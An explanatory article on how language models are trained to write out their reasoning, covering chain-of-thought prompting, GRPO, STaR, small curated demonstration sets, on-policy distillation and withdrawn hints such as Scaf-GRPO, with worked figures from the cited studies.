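# Training AI Models to Show Their Reasoning: Demonstration, Support, Feedback and Reflection

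## Showing reasoning instead of giving a bare answer: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When someone asks it a question, it can answer at once (a *bare answer*) or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Developers now train their strongest models to write the steps. This training resembles an apprenticeship in that the model imitates worked solutions, gets help that the trainers later withdraw, receives feedback, and reviews its own work.

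*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a school problem to illustrate the difference that showing reasoning can make. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? The researchers placed a solved problem about tennis balls before this question. When the solved problem gave only its answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When it included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

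People draw three different conclusions from examples like this:

- writing the steps improves the answer;
- the steps let somebody else check the answer;
- the steps reveal how the model reached the answer.

These need separate evidence. The evidence for improvement was good from the start, but the gains depended on the model's size and the number of steps in the problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google). Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent nonsense, and on one-step problems the gain was tiny or negative. Wei and colleagues also ran two controls, one in which the model printed a row of dots instead of the steps and one in which it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as bare answers, so neither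 extra length alone nor reasoning given after the answer helped these models.

Written reasoning lets a reader find errors that a bare answer hides. The same researchers read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found two that had done so by luck, through faulty steps. They also read 50 wrong solutions. Of these, 46% were nearly right apart from a slip such as a calculation error, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also says that written intermediate results give outsiders more to verify.

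Wei and colleagues cautiously described the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" that suggests how the model *might* have arrived at an answer, and left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. A reader can confirm that 23 − 20 = 3 without learning whether the model relied on that line. Researchers call the match between the written steps and what produced the answer *faithfulness*, and testing it requires separate experiments.

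Researchers were training models to write out rationales for arithmetic by 2017, before the practice got its name. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, for long addition, polynomials and the execution of computer programs. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a large enough model could do this without extra training if the prompt included a few worked examples. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published its training method.

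### Why written steps add computation

Models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a long one. To produce each token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a *forward pass*. It then adds the new token to the text and starts the next pass.

A model uses the same number of layers for every question. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but does not add layers, so a bare answer to a hard question gets no more consecutive stages of work than a bare answer to an easy one. Nye and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why models failed at long sums. Written steps get around the limit because each token the model writes goes back into the first layer as input. Once the model has written "3" in the apple problem, the next pass can start from 3 and only has to do the addition.

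Their addition experiment shows the effect. The researchers trained models on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, and larger ones were more accurate on the longer sums. Models without a scratchpad failed at every size tested, up to a billion parameters. The scratchpad did not always help. Trained on only 374 programming tasks, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that predicted the output directly.

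Theorists have made the argument precise for transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that, intuitively, the network's depth limits how many serial computations it can do without written steps, while writing T steps raises the number to T. The proof that this makes more problems solvable assumes standard conjectures in complexity theory. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain of steps can simulate any Turing machine, and therefore any computer program.

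Those results concern what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what an already trained transformer can do without its chain. It defines the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it, and proves that a model scores no higher than the ceiling when its chain is replaced with filler or a restatement of the question. No training method can change this, since the limit applies when the model answers.

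One of their tests gives a model a list of rearrangements of five objects and asks for the single rearrangement that results from doing them all in order. Small transformers trained to write the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased these written results.

Nobody knows the ceiling on competition mathematics, but erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Models far smaller than 100 billion parameters can therefore depend heavily on written steps once they have been trained to produce them. The threshold that Wei and colleagues found applied to prompting.

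Shuffling the sentences of the chain did no harm, but shuffling its tokens did as much harm as erasing it. He and colleagues explain that the final pass only has to extract the answer from a finished chain, and whole sentences still state the answer in any order. None of their theorems requires the chain to be faithful, or even readable by humans, so a chain can be necessary for the answer and still be a poor explanation of it.

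*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how much a model can do without writing anything down. It counts the longest run of elementary operations that can take place between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations (the 1-billion-parameter model) to 11,662 (the 27-billion-parameter model). The models may not use that many, but the bounds leave ample room for a two-step sum about apples. Only sufficiently long serial work has to pass through the text, so the written steps are a better guide to a model's reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones.

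### How training changes what a model writes

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on example texts. The trainers take a question with a worked solution and adjust the model's parameters so that each token of the solution becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For 29 + 57, the worked solution used by Nye and colleagues shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and ends with 86. People can write such solutions, a program can generate them, or the trainers can keep the model's own attempts that end in the right answer.

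In *preference training*, a person or another model marks one of two outputs as better, and training makes that output more probable relative to the other. Both outputs can be imperfect, so nobody has to write a perfect solution.

*Reinforcement learning with checkable answers* goes further and supplies no steps. The model writes its own attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the task is to write code, and returns a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

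A common way to turn those rewards into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, a number that sets how hard training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

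Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Older methods train a separate model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of computation (*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models*, 2025).

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 1.5, and dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, apart from rounding. (Dividing by 7 instead of 8, as is common for samples, would give +1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

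GRPO's division by the standard deviation is contested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that it favours problems on which nearly all attempts agree. A single success in eight attempts gets about +2.65, while each success in an even split gets +1. However, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the whole update for a problem scales with the standard deviation, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four. Without the division, the update scales with the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.11 for one success and 0.25 for four. The division therefore narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups but does not reverse it.

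Every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a sound step is penalized if the attempt fails, and a mistake gets the same +1.73 as the other tokens if the attempt happens to succeed. *Process supervision* is meant to fix this by giving feedback on individual steps.

### Cognitive apprenticeship

The comparison with apprenticeship comes from research on schools. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987), a report that became a book chapter in 1989, starts from an account of tailors' apprentices in West Africa. An apprentice tailor can watch the master cut and sew, and a badly made garment shows where the work went wrong. A pupil learning to read or do mathematics sees almost nothing of what an expert does, because most of it is thinking, and the teacher can't see the pupil's thinking either. The report proposes six methods for making this thinking visible.

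| Method | What the teacher does | Nearest counterpart in model training |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Performs the task while voicing the thoughts behind it | Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions |
| Coaching | Watches the student work and offers hints and feedback | Rewards or preference marks on the model's own attempts |
| Scaffolding | Does the parts the student cannot yet manage, then gradually stops | Hints or partial solutions that trainers add and later withdraw |
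| Articulation | Gets the student to put reasoning into words | Writing a chain of thought before the answer |
| Reflection | Has the student compare their own process with an expert's | Training on reviews and corrections of the model's own attempts |
| Exploration | Pushes the student to pose and solve problems alone | Reinforcement learning on attempts that nobody demonstrated |

There is some evidence that the methods work on people. Collins, Brown and Holum (1991), in a later article also called *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, report a pilot study of a reading method based on similar ideas, in which poor readers went from 15% to 85% on comprehension tests after about twenty sessions. This isn't evidence about neural networks, but AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) traces work on hints for language models back to educational theories of scaffolding.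 "Scaffolding" also means the software around an AI agent, so "support" is the safer term. The methods have also been used with the model as the teacher. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (2026) used all six to prompt a model to mentor human designers, who sometimes preferred the ordinary version.

Some rows of the table are only approximate matches. In ordinary reinforcement learning the trainers choose the problem, whereas Collins and his co-authors treat choosing it as part of exploration. They also doubted that every strategy an expert uses can be made explicit, and a model that learns from written solutions gets only what someone wrote down.

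A more serious problem with the comparison is that a model's words play a different role from a pupil's. When a pupil explains a sum aloud, the thinking happens in the pupil's head and the words report it. A teacher can mark the report but cannot directly change the thinking. A model's chain of thought is both the record that people read and part of the working, since each later token depends on the ones before it. When trainers reward that text directly, they change the working as well as the record.

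The style of the text therefore depends on what training has rewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that imitating human writing and training to please human readers both encourage a chain of thought that people can follow. Reinforcement learning on hard problems adds an incentive to write whatever helps reach the answer. They think this incentive has so far shaped the text less than the original training on human writing, and that chains of thought are probably still quite readable. They warn that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training significantly.

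## Learning from demonstrated reasoning

A *demonstration* is a worked solution that a model learns to imitate. A demonstration for 29 + 57 adds 9 and 7 to get 16, carries the 1, adds the tens and then gives 86. An example without reasoning would contain only "86". An explanation written afterwards may contain the same steps as a demonstration, but it puts them after the answer. The order matters because reasoning placed after the answer did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested.

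An explanation written after the answer is known can look exactly like a demonstration of reasoning. Someone who already knows that the answer is 86 can write steps that lead to it and put them before the answer. The model is then trained on these steps as if they were a demonstration, although nobody used them to reach the answer.

### What imitation optimises

Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, written for a question $x$, minimises this loss:

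$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the demonstration's next token after the question and the earlier tokens. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole solution, so the loss equals $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. *STRETCH the Boundaries* writes the loss this way for a method that fine-tunes a model on its own past successes.

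A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The tokens that the model was least likely to write therefore have the most influence on training.

The formula doesn't account for whether a step is true, so it penalizes the model as much for failing to reproduce a false step as for failing to reproduce a true one. It also gives the carried 1 in 29 + 57 the same weight as a comma, because each counts as one token. The text before each predicted token always comes from the demonstration rather than from the model, which causes problems later.

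### STaR: demonstrations from the model's own attempts

People are slow and expensive writers of worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, got a model to write most of them itself. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers and only about ten worked examples. It runs in a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and let the model attempt every question.
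2. Keep each solution that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. If the new solution ends in the right answer, keep it, but delete the hint from the stored prompt.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to the start with the newly trained model, until accuracy stops rising.

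Without the hints, the loop stalls because the model gets no training on the questions it can't solve. The hint lets the model work backwards from the answer to an explanation. The training set then presents this after-the-fact explanation as a demonstration, as if the model had produced it unaided.

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it scored 36.6% when the prompt contained worked examples. Fine-tuning on bare answers raised that to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that had trained on bare answers. These are the best results on the development questions, so they may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Gains were smaller in absolute terms on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where training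 on bare answers scored 5.8%, STaR without hints 10.1%, and STaR with hints 10.7%.

GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, it learned in stages, doing badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered the length below. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone.

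Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with checkable answers. STaR discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO trains the model away from them. STaR also requires a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

### How a lucky guess gets through

The filter checks only the final answer. One CommonsenseQA question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, added that squirrels are not small dogs, and concluded "tree". A solution like this passes because its answer is correct, even though its steps don't support it.

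How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses blindly on the other 60. With five options, 12 guesses will be right on average, so 12 of the 52 solutions kept (23%) contain worthless steps. With two options, 30 of the 70 kept (43%) do. This problem is rare in addition, since a wrong line in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum.

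When Zelikman and colleagues raised the randomness of the model's output to collect more right answers, they also collected more right answers reached through bad reasoning, and the models trained on them were consistently worse. On arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless.

The filter is weakest on solutions written with a hint, because the model can copy the answer. In runs that left some hints in the training examples, the model learned to do just that. Asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and then answered "train station", as hinted. (Later methods give hints during reinforcement learning and then withdraw them, and the effect of such training on faithfulness needs its own tests.)

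Filters can check an example's reasoning steps as well as its answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that choosing examples whose steps are relevant and follow from one another improves results further.

### How few demonstrations are enough

By early 2025 researchers could collect long chains of thought from reasoning models, and two groups found that training another model on surprisingly few of them was enough to change its behaviour. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

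In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the AIME24 score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

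In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed tens of millions of maths problems down to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed. They chose solutions that were well organised and clearly explained, with frequent checks. Fine-tuning on these examples raised their model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 16.5% to 57.1%.

Before training, the same model scored 26.7% in s1 and 16.5% in LIMO. s1 used the model's single most probable answer, while LIMO averaged 16 samples. Because of this difference in testing, and because one problem is worth 3.3 points, differences of a few points between such papers mean very little, but a jump of 23 or 40 points is meaningful.

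The small datasets also took a lot of work to build. The 817 examples were selected through a huge search, and their solutions came partly from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Selection clearly mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 examples chosen only for variety, it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, but the 95% interval for its difference from their final selection of 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 points, so the test doesn't show which set is better.

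#### What the model already had to know

Both groups think the demonstrations bring out an ability that the model acquired in its original training. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who gave the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, a model with the same size and design as the newer one but originally trained on poorer mathematical data. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% compared with 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

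Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found something similar using a different method. Before fine-tuning, they had models answer each question many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Fine-tuning on 17,000 long solutions did about as well as taking the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained almost nothing from the training. Changing fewer than 5% of the parameters worked as well as changing them all, which also suggests that the models acquired little new knowledge.

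Training on demonstrations can also make a model worse. Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 shorter solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and its average score on ten tests fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. When Li and colleagues used the short solutions from the same collection, the score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. A correct but terse solution may be fine for a reader but a poor example for this model to imitate.

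#### Evidence from 2026

Newer work supports the claim that a small set of examples can train a model well, but not the stronger claim that size stops mattering. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a method for selecting examples. A model trained on 1,000 selected examples came within 0.6% of the performance of one trained on all of M23k, a curated collection. Another, trained on 5,000 mathematics examples, matched OpenThinker-7B, which had trained on 89,000.

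Repetition may be part of the explanation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds, across several models and data sources, that many passes over a small dataset work better than fewer passes over a larger one for the same number of training updates. Nobody has a good explanation for this, because repetition makes the model memorise the examples, which is usually a bad sign in machine learning.

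The cleanest comparison comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways, each with 640 updates:

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | Worst |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | Much better |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | Best |

The researchers conclude that variety still helps. But the best run also processed eight times as many examples in total as either of the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Much larger sets had already proved useful. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 demonstrations scored 72.6% on AIME24, well above both s1 and LIMO.

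### What the model picks up from a demonstration

Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately allowed wrong solutions into their training data. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, which raises the question of what the model learned from them.

Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several deliberately damaged versions of 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. In some versions they changed what the steps contained, and in others they kept the steps but changed how they fitted together. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

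| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

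(The paper's own table prints 56.7 for the untrained model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, a figure that also appears in the text. The correction matters slightly: shuffled steps left the model a little above its starting point, not below it.)

Training on wrong answers lowered the average score by only 3.2 points. Most of that drop comes from AIME24, where the model solved three fewer problems out of 30, so the true effect could easily be smaller or larger. Shuffling lowered the average by 10.2 points and reduced the score on all four tests, so that result is much firmer.

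The content of individual steps matters more than Li and colleagues conclude, although the model tolerates a lot of noise in it. They argue that structure matters and content hardly does, but a long solution with a wrong answer may be sound except at one point. The results on digits can also be explained statistically. When the researchers replaced 70% of digits at random, the original digit still appeared in its place 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% replaced by the same digit), while any other given digit appeared there 7% of the time, so the right digit was still the most likely one. When they replaced all the digits, every digit was equally likely and the score fell to 2.7%.

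The evidence on structure is more convincing. Over 92% of the answers from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made. Training had taught it to sound like a careful reasoner, but the loss only trains a model to continue the preceding text, and shuffled steps no longer follow from the text before them. A model trained with 67% of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the untrained model, yet scored 53.5%, which is no improvement.

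This does not contradict He and colleagues' finding that shuffling the sentences of finished chains did no harm, because reading an answer from a chain is much easier than writing the chain.

The deletion result has limited scope because Li and colleagues removed steps at random, which left gaps throughout the demonstrations but kept the final write-up intact. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) proposes making training cheaper by cutting one block from the middle of each chain and keeping the beginning and end. A chain can probably lose material if the rest is still coherent.

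Student models also copy unhelpful structure. According to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), solutions by DeepSeek-R1 often jump to a new idea before following the last one through. Models trained on these solutions do the same and get stuck in redundant branches, which may make them worse at new problems. The paper proposes removing the solutions that branch most from the training data.

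#### Habits that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

Demonstrations may matter most for what a model can learn afterwards. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) starts by comparing two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both received the same kind of reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but Qwen improved much more.

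In one study, Qwen naturally showed four habits before reinforcement learning that Llama mostly didn't: checking a result, backtracking from a dead end, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. When Llama was first trained on texts curated for these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

The researchers changed the habits and then saw the result change, which is better evidence of a cause than the original comparison between two models that differed in many ways. A causal link is also plausible because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. But the study covers only two small models and one game, Countdown. Checking and backtracking mattered most there, and the researchers expect other tasks to favour other habits. Trained self-correction directly addresses a separate question, whether a model that backtracks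 actually repairs its mistakes.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

During supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text. When it answers questions alone, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. The demonstrations included no examples of how to continue after those mistakes. Errors compound because one mistake can lead to text unlike the training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

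Long answers make this worse. The model that Li and colleagues trained on QwQ's solutions wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME24 problem. Suppose one token in 10,000 takes a student somewhere the demonstrations don't cover. The chance of getting through 15,902 tokens without this happening is $0.9999^{15902}$, or about 20%. Demonstrations that include backtracking help because they show some recoveries, but only from the teacher's errors. STaR uses the student's own text but throws away the failures, so it gives no direct guidance on the places where the student goes wrong.

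*On-policy distillation* gives that guidance. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained.) The student writes an attempt. The teacher writes nothing, but processes the student's text and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the standard objective:

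$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how far distribution $p$ is from $q$, and is zero when they agree. In practice each token that the student wrote can receive a reward of its own:

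$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the 29 + 57 example, the student has written 6 as the ones digit of 9 + 7 and must now write the digit to carry. It gives "0" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. If the student writes "0", the reward is log(0.02/0.6), about −3.4. If it writes "1", the reward is about +0.9. The penalty applies to the wrong digit, whereas GRPO would penalize the whole attempt. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method with this precision and with reducing the compounding of errors.

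The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Suppose a problem has two good first steps, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5 while the student gives 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other. The objective above, called *reverse* KL, is 0.64 here. With the distributions swapped (*forward* KL), it is 1.61. Reverse KL therefore lets a student settle on one good method, while forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might do.

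On-policy distillation needs more access to the teacher than ordinary demonstrations do, because training uses the teacher's probabilities, which text alone does not provide. Computing the full divergence requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reduces this to the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities. Developers can also use several teachers, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and send each question to the teacher for its subject.

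Much of the 2026 research concerns failures. The teacher scores text written by the student, which may be text that the teacher would never have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must check how reliable the scores are on the student's own attempts. After a student's mistake, the teacher may favour tokens that correct it, but because the teacher is also a language model, it may instead favour tokens that smoothly continue the mistaken argument. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) takes its title from this problem. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* points to learning signals that vanish. At least one such case follows from the reward formula, which gives zero reward wherever student and teacher assign a token the same probability, even if both are wrong.

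One response is to show the teacher the reference solution. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes *on-policy self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution, so no stronger model is needed. This resembles the hint in STaR, but there the model that sees the answer also writes the text, and can justify the answer with nonsense. In self-distillation, the student writes the text without seeing the answer, and the teacher only scores it.

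*When to Follow the Teacher* also deals with advice that is good in itself but wrong for the student. For example, a strong teacher may prefer an elegant first step that the student cannot complete. The paper's method estimates whether a token the teacher prefers would raise the student's expected reward if the student continued from there, and gives the token a positive weight if so and a negative weight if not.

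## Hints and other support that is later withdrawn

A demonstration gives a model a whole solution to imitate. *Support* gives it some help with a problem and leaves it to do the rest. Help counts as support here if it meets three conditions:

- it fits what the learner can't yet do alone;
- it leaves part of the work to the learner;
- the teacher later takes it away.

If a model forgets to carry when adding 29 + 57, support could be a reminder to carry. Giving it an easier problem such as 21 + 57 isn't support, because that sum needs no carrying and the model doesn't practise the step it was missing. The "Scaffolder" in *STRETCH the Boundaries* also changes the problem, writing new ones of suitable difficulty without giving any help with them. The software "scaffold" around an AI agent isn't support either, because it stays in place while the agent works.

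### Problems that every attempt fails

Support is useful in reinforcement learning because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails. With a pass rate of 1%, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 92% of the time, so the model rarely learns from the hardest problems.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this the "learning cliff" in *Scaf-GRPO*. When they trained a small model with ordinary GRPO, the number of problems on which every attempt failed fell sharply at first and then levelled off. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out such problems, which makes training more stable but means the model doesn't learn from them. STaR's hints addressed a similar difficulty.

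### Scaf-GRPO: hints after repeated failure

Scaf-GRPO adds hints to the prompt, but only for problems on which the whole group has failed. Before training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reads each problem with its reference solution and writes three tiers of hints. For a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 cm and an unknown longest side, they look roughly like this:

| Tier | What it gives | Example |
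|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A fact or formula | Pythagoras' theorem, a² + b² = c² |
| Planning | The order of the steps, without calculations | Substitute the two short sides, then take the square root |
| Solution | Actual steps of the solution | 4² + 3² = 16 + 9 = 25 |

Each tier has four levels, and each level adds one more item to the hint. Training then works as follows:

1. For the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints. Many early failures have simple causes, such as an unfamiliar answer format, and disappear with practice.
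2. After that, whenever all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model tries again with the first knowledge item in the prompt, then with the first two, and so on. If the whole tier fails, it moves on to planning hints and then to solution hints.
3. The search stops at the first correct answer. This attempt replaces one of the eight failures, chosen at random.
4. GRPO calculates the advantages as usual. The success gets about +2.65 and each of the seven remaining failures about −0.38.
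5. If all twelve hinted attempts fail, the group stays as it was and teaches nothing.

The search is meant to find the weakest hint that works, but the model gets only one attempt at each level, so the result depends partly on luck. With a pass rate of 5% and useless hints, twelve more attempts would produce at least one success 46% of the time. The paper's comparisons don't include twelve extra attempts without hints, which would have been a useful control.

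Strong hints can also reveal the answer. In the triangle example, the fourth solution item states that the side is 5 cm. As with STaR's hints, a model that copies this answer gets the same score as one that works it out.

#### What the update trains

GRPO's update uses the probability the model gives each token it wrote. For the hinted attempt, Scaf-GRPO calculates this probability with the hint still in the prompt, so training makes the solution more likely when the hint is present. The group's attempts without the hint all failed, and training directly makes those failures less likely. Any ability to solve the problem without the hint has to carry over from practice with it.

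Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the hint for the update, much as STaR does. The probabilities with and without the hint differed so much that GRPO's limit on the size of updates often took effect. The resulting model averaged 47.3% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 50.9% for Scaf-GRPO and 45.2% for GRPO without hints.

#### How much it helped

None of the tests included hints. In the headline result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.0% on AIME24 with GRPO and 43.3% with Scaf-GRPO, a difference of four problems out of 30. These scores are based on the model's single most probable answer to each problem. When the researchers averaged 16 sampled answers instead, the scores were 30.7% with GRPO and 35.6% with Scaf-GRPO.

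The method helped all five trained models, but the gains were also smaller under the more reliable measure. The table gives averages over the seven tests.

| Model | GRPO, 16 samples (%) | Scaf-GRPO, 16 samples (%) | Gain, 16 samples | Gain, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.5 | 39.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.8 | 48.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 43.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
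| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.4 | 26.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.7 | 54.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Starting training without hints seems to help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.2% when hints were available from the start, and between 49.5% and 50.9% when the first 10% to 40% of training had no hints. The size of the effect is uncertain because the scores are based on one answer per problem, and eight AIME problems account for 3.8 of the 4.7 points between 46.2% and 50.9%. Starting with solution hints (48.4%) or revealing a whole tier at once (47.7%) worked less well than the gradual search, but the size of these differences is also uncertain.

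A rival approach gives the model the opening of a reference solution and lets it continue. Zhang and colleagues argue that this forces the model down a fixed path. As evidence, they report that Scaf-GRPO scored 48.1% over 16 samples, compared with 44.9% for LUFFY, a method that learns from a stronger model's solutions. But they also describe LUFFY as adding complete expert solutions to the group, so the comparison doesn't directly test giving the model only an opening.

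### Support that fades on a schedule

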